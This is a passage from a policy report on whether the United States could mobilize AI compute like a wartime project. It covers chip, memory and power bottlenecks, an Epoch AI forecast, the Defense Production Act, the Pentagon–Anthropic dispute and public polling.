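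OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. Redirecting everything to research would therefore have doubled its research compute. That sounds like a lot, but OpenAI's total compute had been growing fourfold a year. The time gained from a one-time increase depends on how fast compute is already growing:

Years of growth gained = ln(multiple gained) / ln(yearly growth factor)

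With fourfold yearly growth, doubling research compute is equivalent to half a year of growth. The table applies the same formula to larger pools of chips, starting from the half of OpenAI's compute used for research. It also shows the largest training run each pool could complete in 100 days if the chips averaged 40 percent of full speed.

| Chips in use at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run (operations) | Growth gained |
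|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and training half | 0.9 million | 6 × 10²⁷ | – |
| All of OpenAI's | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 6 months |
| Those of all five leading developers | 6.1 million | 4 × 10²⁸ | 17 months |
| All AI chips running worldwide | 12–16 million | 0.8–1.1 × 10²⁹ | About 2 years |

The lower rows are upper limits because they ignore the distance between chips and the differences in their designs. Even so, pooling every running AI chip in the world would have gained only about two years, and nobody could have repeated it.

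Developers could also redirect some compute within research, where most of it goes to experiments and a minority to the final training runs of new models. Epoch AI found the same pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company in a hurry could pause its experiments and put all its research chips into one training run. It would have a bigger model sooner but would know less about how to build the next one.

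The five leading developers used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, image and video generators, robotics, biology, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI, the five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies could in principle release a great deal of compute for frontier research. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and businesses that use Google's own models, and Meta's recommender systems support the advertising business that pays for its research.

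Meta has already redirected some of its compute to frontier AI. Outside analysts thought it divided its AI chips about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025, but late that year it made frontier AI a much higher priority. OpenAI and Anthropic have been paying for a growing share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two together had 20 percent of the total and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. The reserve outside the leading labs is therefore shrinking, and there would probably be less of it to redirect in a 2028 mobilization.

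### Making more chips

New AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, close to the tripling of US munitions output in 1941. Part of the growth comes from better chips, since each dollar buys around 30 percent more computation every year. Epoch AI notes that growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, and may have slowed a little more since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

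A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced logic dies. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the memory. TSMC then joins the parts by a process called advanced packaging. Production depends on whichever input is scarcest:

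Chips made = the smallest of (logic supply / logic per chip), (memory supply / memory per chip) and (packaging supply / packaging per chip)

If factories had enough logic for five million chips but enough memory for only one million, they could finish only one million, and buying more logic would not raise that number.

The scarcest input to AI chips has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. In the second half of 2025, four US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) bought nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. As of May 2026, all three suppliers of this memory had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. A Federal Reserve note (2026) also calls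 this memory a binding constraint.

Packaging may also still be in short supply. *The AI Hardware Primer*, by williamdavid, reports that TSMC has allocated all of its packaging capacity through 2027. This source is weaker than Epoch AI's data, but in November 2026 the International Energy Agency also listed packaging among current shortages.

Money can only partly shorten the wait for memory chips. Big customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of those machines. A government with a large AI budget would therefore be offering suppliers money, which they already have plenty of.

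A faster way to get more memory is to take it from other products. In December 2026 Android Authority reported an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of both phones and computers to fall about 14 percent. It also expected phone makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Higher prices are cutting production of cheap phones without any order to do so, roughly as the 1942 ban cut production of civilian cars.

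Logic production has the most spare capacity left. The four US designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic production in 2024 and 2025, while phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. AI companies could outbid those customers, much as the military could have taken over car plants in 1941. But the extra logic is not much use to them yet, because they would need memory and packaging to match. Logic is also likely to become scarcer as Nvidia's next chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

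### Building data centers and supplying power

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Colossus 1 took about four months. Epoch AI estimates these times from satellite images and permits, counting from when workers visibly begin clearing or building. Once a roof is finished, it normally allows another 150 days for workers to fit out the inside, install the chips and connect the network. If power or cooling equipment is still missing then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that it has arrived.

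This measure captures construction time well but understates mobilization time, because it leaves out the months before construction when a company has to find land, arrange power and order chips. The company gives the go-ahead earlier than the start date in the data, but companies rarely announce that date.

Installation has become faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to get hardware running after delivery in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Faster installation helps less when the chips arrive late.

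Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. Delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment limit growth, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 account of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook. The agency found that planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply, and concluded that companies will not build all of them. Developers can avoid some grid delays by generating power on site, but they then compete with utilities for gas turbines or other generators. Politics may slow projects further. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has asked for a pause on new data-center construction.

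The agency expects the world's data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. The increase is equal to about 59 gigawatts running around the clock. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that developers will complete 183 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States alone by 2032, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's forecast. The later end date explains some of the difference, and data centers do not always draw full power, but one of the two projections is probably quite wrong. The 183 gigawatts already excludes the capacity in the model's pipeline that is never completed, about 43 percent of the total.

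### Epoch AI's national project, 17 months later

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national project with an Apollo-sized budget could complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. Their estimate offers a way to test how well a mobilization forecast holds up.

They also approached the question from the supply of chips. They projected Nvidia's revenue forward, assumed that American buyers would keep their share of the world's AI chips, and arrived at about 27 million H100-equivalents. They put the resulting training run at about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Using the H100's speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the arithmetic gives a lower figure:

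27 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹

That is very close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which lies between their two estimates. A run that size would be about 500 times the largest known when they wrote. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that size in about 2029 or 2030, so a project that reached it by the end of 2027 would be roughly two years ahead of the trend.

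| | Berg and Ho's project, July 2025 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $122 billion (Manhattan-sized) to $244 billion (Apollo-sized) a year | Five US companies on course to spend over $800 billion in 2026 |
| Chips | 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 | About 14 million owned by the same five at the end of 2025, with sales growing 2.5-fold a year |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts at one site | Largest site about 1 gigawatt; largest planned about 2.3 gigawatts, in 2028 |
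| Training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | Largest known run about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Berg and Ho were too cautious about chips. At the growth rate since 2024, the five hyperscalers probably passed 27 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026, more than a year early and without a national project. That is an extrapolation, and it includes some chips that are abroad or not yet running. But private spending has grown so much that only a large error in the estimate would change the conclusion.

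Berg and Ho's power estimate looks much too low. They estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.74 million at the end of 2025, or about 1,100 watts each. Chips become around 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so those bought in 2027 might need half as much. Even then, 27 million would need about 15 gigawatts. One possible reason for the gap is that Berg and Ho included the chips' average speed, 40 percent of the maximum, in their power assumptions. A chip doing 40 percent of its maximum arithmetic can still draw most of its maximum power, because moving data also takes energy.

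Putting 7.4 gigawatts at a single site is an even bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1.04 gigawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Even if that continued, a 7.4-gigawatt site would not exist until about early 2029. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

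Berg and Ho chose a single site because it was the hardest case for power. Spreading the run over several sites would avoid the problem but require very good connections between them. In a separate forecast reported by Modern Power Systems, Epoch AI and the power-industry research institute EPRI estimated that one leading training run could require more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. On that trend, the national project would need more power than was forecast for the industry's largest run, and would need it two or three years earlier.

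The largest known training run is far below the target. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though there have probably been larger ones, because developers disclose much less than they used to. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done about 24 times as many operations as Grok 4's run in 100 days. Companies with enough chips for a much bigger run have evidently preferred to use most of them for customers and experiments, so the amount of available compute does not predict the size of the next model.

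Some of Berg and Ho's assumptions are still untested, including strong political support and no war over Taiwan. They admitted that such a war might itself prompt a national project. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so a war that made the United States want more chips could also cut off its supply. By contrast, the fall of France in 1940 alarmed American leaders but left American factories untouched.

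The estimate of about one year for pooling alone has held up better. At the end of 2025 the five leading developers had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI by itself, which equals 11 months of progress at fourfold annual growth. Adding money would now help less, because an Apollo-sized budget is less than a third of what the five hyperscalers alone will spend on capital projects in 2026. With memory sold out, most of that budget would raise prices or take chips from other buyers. New factories could contribute very little, because a 100-day run would have to start by late September 2027 to finish that year.

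### AI investment as a share of the economy

A single figure for AI investment can mislead, because some analysts count spending inside the United States and others count spending by American companies anywhere. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) counted spending inside the United States and found that AI-related data centers, computers and networking made up about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure made up about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent from 2015 to 2022.

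| Effort | Share of US GDP | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| National security, 1943 | 42.1% | Year's spending |
| Railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% | Yearly average |
| Telecommunications and fiber, 1996–2003 | 1.10% | Yearly average |
| NASA, fiscal year 1966 | About 0.8% | Peak |
| Manhattan Project | About 0.4% | Peak |
| AI investment in the United States, early 2026 | About 0.8% | One quarter |
| AI investment worldwide, 2026 | About 3% | Annualized, relative to US GDP |
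| Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, 2025–2032 | 3.63% | Projected yearly average |

By the narrower measure, AI investment's share in early 2026 was twice the Manhattan Project's peak and equal to NASA's. Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70 percent a year, so the share was probably above 1 percent by the end of 2026. The share is an estimate because national statistics do not separate AI computers from others. Epoch AI treats spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI-related and made its own estimate of networking spending.

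The 3 percent figure includes data centers in other countries, so it is less suitable for comparison with an American government program. It is useful as a measure of demand on the chip industry, because a data center's location doesn't change how many chips it needs.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63 percent is a projection for a buildout that would cost about $10.3 trillion over eight years. The projection assumes a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt, roughly two-thirds for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power. *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026) warns against treating such a scenario as a prediction. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the historical comparisons use different methods, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

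Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five hyperscalers to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they are relying more on loans, leases and outside investors. The buildout could therefore slow if lenders lose confidence. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August, after studying Anthropic's plans, that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the next thing to stop the growth of frontier compute.

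### Already mobilized, or only just begun

These figures support two different views. One is that the market has already carried out the mobilization that advocates of an AI Manhattan Project propose. Spending has passed the peaks of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, suppliers have sold out, and phone buyers are paying more because AI companies are buying so much memory. On this view, a government that started such a project now would find little spare capacity to mobilize.

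The other view is that the United States in 2026 resembles the United States in 1940, when national security spending was 2.2 percent of GDP. It rose to more than 40 percent within three years. If AI takes about 1 percent of GDP, the other 99 percent goes to other uses. McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* provides some support for this view. In the three years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, data-center investment tripled, but total private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because many other kinds fell. So far, the AI boom has not required Americans to invest a larger share of their income.

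The first view is probably right for the next year or so, and the second becomes more plausible over three years or longer. Most of the uncommitted economy can't make memory chips. Construction crews could put up more data centers, and a government could divert electricity to them from other users, but the buildings would stand empty until suppliers had more chips to sell. Similarly, the industry that was idle in 1940 contributed most after the new munitions plants had opened.

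The United States also has less control over the scarcest inputs than it had in 1940, when it could build an ammunition plant with American machine tools, steel and engineers. Most of the companies that would have to expand first in an AI mobilization are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and Micron is American, but the United States could commit a tenth of its economy to AI and still have to wait for foreign firms to install their machines.

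## Who could order an AI mobilization and what would prompt one

Most American AI chips belong to companies that already have uses for them. A government that wanted those chips for a single project would have to outbid other customers, persuade the owners or order them to cooperate. The main law for giving such orders is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. In early December 2026, most of the act was due to expire within days.

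### Orders, money and agreements

The act has three surviving parts, called titles. Under Title I, as published by FindLaw, the president can require a company to accept a defense contract and fill it ahead of all others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use it to make an engineer stay and do the work.

Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, a contract or subcontract with this preference is a "rated order". Rated orders have two grades, DO and DX, and DX takes priority. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of programs, which has prevented the overuse that made the wartime A-1 rating nearly useless.

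Under Title III, the government pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, grants and promises to buy. This is the modern, much smaller counterpart of the federal money that built munitions plants in the 1940s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic law. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, the whole request would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt of data center capacity, less than the largest site already has.

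Title III money can go only to businesses in the United States, Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. It therefore can't pay to expand most of the factories that limit chip production, including TSMC's in Taiwan, the memory plants in South Korea and those of the Dutch company that makes lithography machines. Micron's American plants could presumably qualify.

Presidents have interpreted "defense" very broadly. In April 2026 President Trump declared natural gas transmission and storage essential to national defense. By October some of the Defense Production Act money was going to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool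 for subsidizing favored industries. A president who wanted to finance power for data centers could therefore cite recent precedents.

Among other powers, Title VII lets the government collect information from companies. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, under an order since rescinded. Title VII also allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements, which give them a defense if they are accused of breaking antitrust law. Medical suppliers shared information under such agreements during the pandemic. AI developers could use one to pool chips or safety research. It is less clear whether they could use one to slow down together, since Congress wrote the act mainly to increase supply.

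The government turned to Title VII of the Defense Production Act after the war with Iran depleted American munitions. On June 11, 2026, Trump signed a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Title VII requires a finding in those words before the president can consult companies about a voluntary agreement, so the aim was probably to get suppliers talking to one another. The Pentagon already puts priority ratings on most of its weapons contracts, so rating more of them would have helped little.

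### An expiry date of December 11

Most of the act is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law then extended it to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). The president signed the stopgap law on September 2, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

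Unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act again, the president will lose the power to issue new priority orders and finance new capacity. The provision on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, so competing developers could still cooperate under government supervision (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A long lapse looks unlikely, because Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times.

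The same stopgap law bars the Pentagon from using its funds to start producing new items or to raise production above the rate that fiscal 2026 money can support. A mobilization needs both authority and money. For ten weeks, officials had the authority to move their orders to the front of a factory's queue, but the funding limits left them little freedom to order anything new.

A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Its main restriction would limit the president's use of Title I priority orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Present law largely lets the president decide when to use them. Since a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation,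 the change would probably do more to prevent quiet, routine use than to stop a real mobilization.

The bill's financial rules might matter more. After the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in the mining company MP Materials, the committee proposed barring deals that would leave the government with 15 percent or more of a company's shares. The bill would also limit a subsidy to one year, with renewals of up to 180 days, though a chip factory takes several years to build. But it would remove a rule that some projects over $50 million need their own act of Congress, along with the power to waive that rule, which presidents have regularly used.

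Neither version of the act has much of an organization to administer it. In 2009 Congress told the president to appoint an executive director for the committee that coordinates the act's use. No president did, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2014. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which used the act during the pandemic, said it might not have had enough trained staff. A shortage of experienced staff also delayed the wartime Controlled Materials Plan, and a government planning to allocate the country's compute should expect a similar delay.

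### What an AI company would have to do

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the demands the government might make of a developer. The main legal question, in his analysis, is whether the government wants something the company already sells. The table extends that reasoning to chips and power.

| Demand | Legal footing | What it would add |
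|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Well established | Faster access to an existing model |
| Give one project first claim on existing chips or rented compute | Broad wording, little used since the Korean War | At most a one-time gain of about a year's growth |
| Deliver turbines and grid equipment to chosen sites first | A separate clause on energy supplies | Earlier power there, later power elsewhere |
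| Supply an existing model without the developer's usage limits | Disputed | New uses for the same model |
| Retrain a model or build a new one | Hardest to defend | A new model, if the staff cooperate |

The law doesn't clearly say whether the government can order a company to make a new product. Federal agencies have interpreted it as letting them force a company to accept a contract for something it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant that power. The regulations partly support Baker, because they let a company refuse a rated order for an item it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts have also become reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague laws.

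If the government demanded a model without usage limits, it could argue that the model itself stays the same and only the terms of sale change. The developer could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell the unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language on allocation somewhat favors the government.

Forced retraining would be harder to justify. The act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which helps the government's case. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the developer could argue that an order to remove the model's safeguards compels the company to express values it rejects. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused to order Apple to help, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law.

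An order to train a far larger model would raise some of the same problems, since no developer has made one that large either. But the government could probably get one through a good contract, because developers already want to train larger models.

Title I is better suited to redirecting capacity than to adding it. Chips are the easiest thing to allocate. A rated order could make Nvidia deliver to a national project before its other customers, and an allocation order might reserve part of a cloud company's data centers. But the chip supply is among the hardest things to increase, and neither order could make a South Korean factory produce more memory.

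Under a separate energy clause, the president can require priority for equipment orders to "maximize domestic energy supplies" after making certain findings, according to CustomsMobile's *Priority in contracts and orders*. A new power station fits that purpose better than a data center, so officials would probably apply the clause to the plant supplying the site. If the turbine maker is already at full capacity, another utility will have to wait longer for its turbines.

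### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, came close to testing Title I on an AI developer. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

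Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records his threat to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and cut it off from the department and its contractors. It also records a threat that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, which would treat the company as essential.

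Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk but did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) separates a designation under a law on federal purchasing from one under a law on defense contracts. The courts reached opposite results:

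- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the defense law. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards, and had backed away from its claim that the company could reach into Claude through a back door once the military was using it.
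- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the purchasing law. Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November.

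Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal Lin's ruling as well. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that the armed forces can't make plans that depend on an essential supplier if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That would be a strong reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do, but it is a weaker reason to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

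No court has decided whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. The department could more easily turn to other leading developers, which had reportedly accepted its terms, at least for unclassified work. A project that needed every large developer's chips would not have that option. Anthropic held about a fifth of the compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, so a government trying to pool that compute would lose a large share of it by blacklisting Anthropic.

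The dispute had lasted seven months when the appeals court ruled, but a Title I order could take effect much sooner. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and to ask a judge for a temporary block, which can come within days. If the judge granted one, the order might be useless for months; otherwise the company would have to obey while the case continued.

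Baker adds that a threat can produce results without any order, so a count of formal orders would understate the government's influence. Congress may limit at least one such threat. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a pending defense bill that would prohibit the Department of War from labeling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

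### Grants and requests

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission relies on funding and cooperation. If all of the $5 billion committed by July 2026 went to its 278 projects, the average would be about $18 million per project. The $5 billion is less than 1 percent of what five American companies were on track to invest that year.

This is a sensible way to get many scientists to try AI on their own problems, but it gives the Energy Department no power to move chips from a commercial chatbot to one large training run.

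Officials have also tried to use their influence to slow work. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. Both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government before the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause.

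The agency had a similar quarrel with academics in the late 1970s. In 1978 it had a secrecy order imposed on George Davida, a computer scientist who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months after protests. A panel of academics and officials then recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing.

A pause can start much faster than a buildup because nobody has to build anything. Two companies hold the results, so a few phone calls might be enough to start one. But OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, which suggests that other developers could repeat them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

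### How the Chinese state directs its firms

Chinese officials have more ways to steer companies than American officials do, and companies have little chance of stopping them in court. A 2010 law on national defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities. Most large private firms have a Communist Party committee, and developers must register public AI services with the internet regulator. Officials also use money to steer companies. In May 2024 the government set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), many times the balance that the American act's fund can carry over at year-end.

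Much of the Chinese government's direction of companies is informal. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the country's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. The companies lost useful hardware, while Chinese chipmakers gained customers. The choice meant less compute in the short term in the hope of having more later, much like the American decision in 1940 to put steel and tools into new plants.

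Authority did not remove the technical obstacles, any more than it had in the Soviet Moon program. According to another Financial Times report, from August 2025, officials encouraged the Chinese developer DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

The Chinese system probably saves the most time between the initial alarm and the order to mobilize, and in redirecting chips that Chinese firms already own. There would be no equivalent of Anthropic's seven months in court. The system helps less with equipment that China can't yet make or buy, and it lets officials commit the whole industry to a bad choice as quickly as to a good one.

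### Commercial rivalry and national alarm

AI companies are already in a hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", The New York Times reported. Within five months, Google had released a competing chatbot and announced the merger of its two main AI laboratories. Fear of falling behind has also helped push annual investment by the five largest American buyers above $800 billion.

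This kind of urgency raises spending but does little to make developers pool what they buy. A developer that fears its competitors will keep its chips to itself, repeat experiments that others have already done, and go on serving customers so that they don't leave. Shared national alarm could in principle change that, just as the war made the 1942 ban on civilian car production acceptable.

The amount of money going into AI is poor evidence of national alarm. Better signs would be a large public budget, rival companies pooling their chips, or a government telling companies to drop profitable work. By early December 2026, none of these had happened in the United States for AI.

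### Claimed Sputnik moments

Commentators often describe a surprising foreign advance as a "Sputnik moment". The phrase is useful only if the advance prompted a response that would not have happened otherwise.

| Event | Whom it alarmed | What followed | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, October 1957 | American public and Congress | The research agency now called DARPA and NASA, both in 1958; a larger missile force | Atlas and Polaris |
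| AlphaGo's victories at Go, March 2016 and May 2017 | Chinese researchers and officials | National AI plan, July 2017 | A narrower AI plan from May 2016 |
| American chip export controls, October 2022 | Chinese government | Third chip fund, May 2024 | Two earlier funds, the first from 2014 |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | American investors | Little new public money | Stargate and a new AI policy |

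DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It performed close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek had reported a surprisingly low training cost for the model it was built on. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump said the release was a wake-up call for American industry.

The timing makes it hard to credit DeepSeek with the American measures that followed. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers, on January 21. Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan on January 23, four days before the shares fell. The plan, published in July, emphasized faster permits, fewer rules and exports of American technology, and had no budget close to Apollo's. Technology companies raised their spending that year, but Microsoft and Meta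 had announced very large increases before the shares fell.

Some later decisions suggest that the government was not alarmed. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved customers in China. Officials who believed they were in a close national race would have had a strong reason to block those sales. The earlier episode looks more like a stock-market shock, which passed once investors decided that cheaper models would increase demand for chips.

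AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, has a somewhat better claim to being a Sputnik moment. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said its victories over the best human players were one for China. Less than two months after the second of these victories, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials can't have written all of it in that time, so that victory probably brought more attention and money to work already under way, as Sputnik did for Polaris.

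The 2022 export controls may be the closest thing to a real alarm, because they took away something China needed. But the new chip fund came 19 months later, and China had already subsidized chipmakers for years. It is worth checking how much of China's response has already happened before treating it as a follower that has yet to react.

### Whether an alarm would bring a sprint or a slowdown

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

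These polls don't rule out a sprint. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI in general, and people might answer differently after a rival had done something frightening. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project came closer to asking about a sprint. In it, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred the greatest possible speed. But people took that survey in calm conditions. Fear of the missile gap helped win funding for hundreds of missiles, even though the gap was mostly imaginary.

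Whether an alarm prompts a mobilization probably depends more on its cause than on how worried the public was beforehand. Sputnik was a rival's success, and the obvious response was to catch up. An accident at home encourages restraint instead. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators approved no new power reactor until 2012, though utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. A disaster caused by an American model would give opponents of data centers a much stronger case, and might lead the public to see a national AI project as part of the danger.

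A single alarm can also lead officials both to speed up defenses and to slow the discovery of new attacks. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer cryptography, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The NSA had also asked the two companies to pause the research behind the warning, according to a report the same week.

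Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The Chinese government is also less exposed to public opinion than an American president, so the same frightening event could slow AI development in one country and speed it up in the other. A forecast that starts with such an event should give some weight to the American go-ahead coming late or never.

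## Estimating how long an AI follower would need

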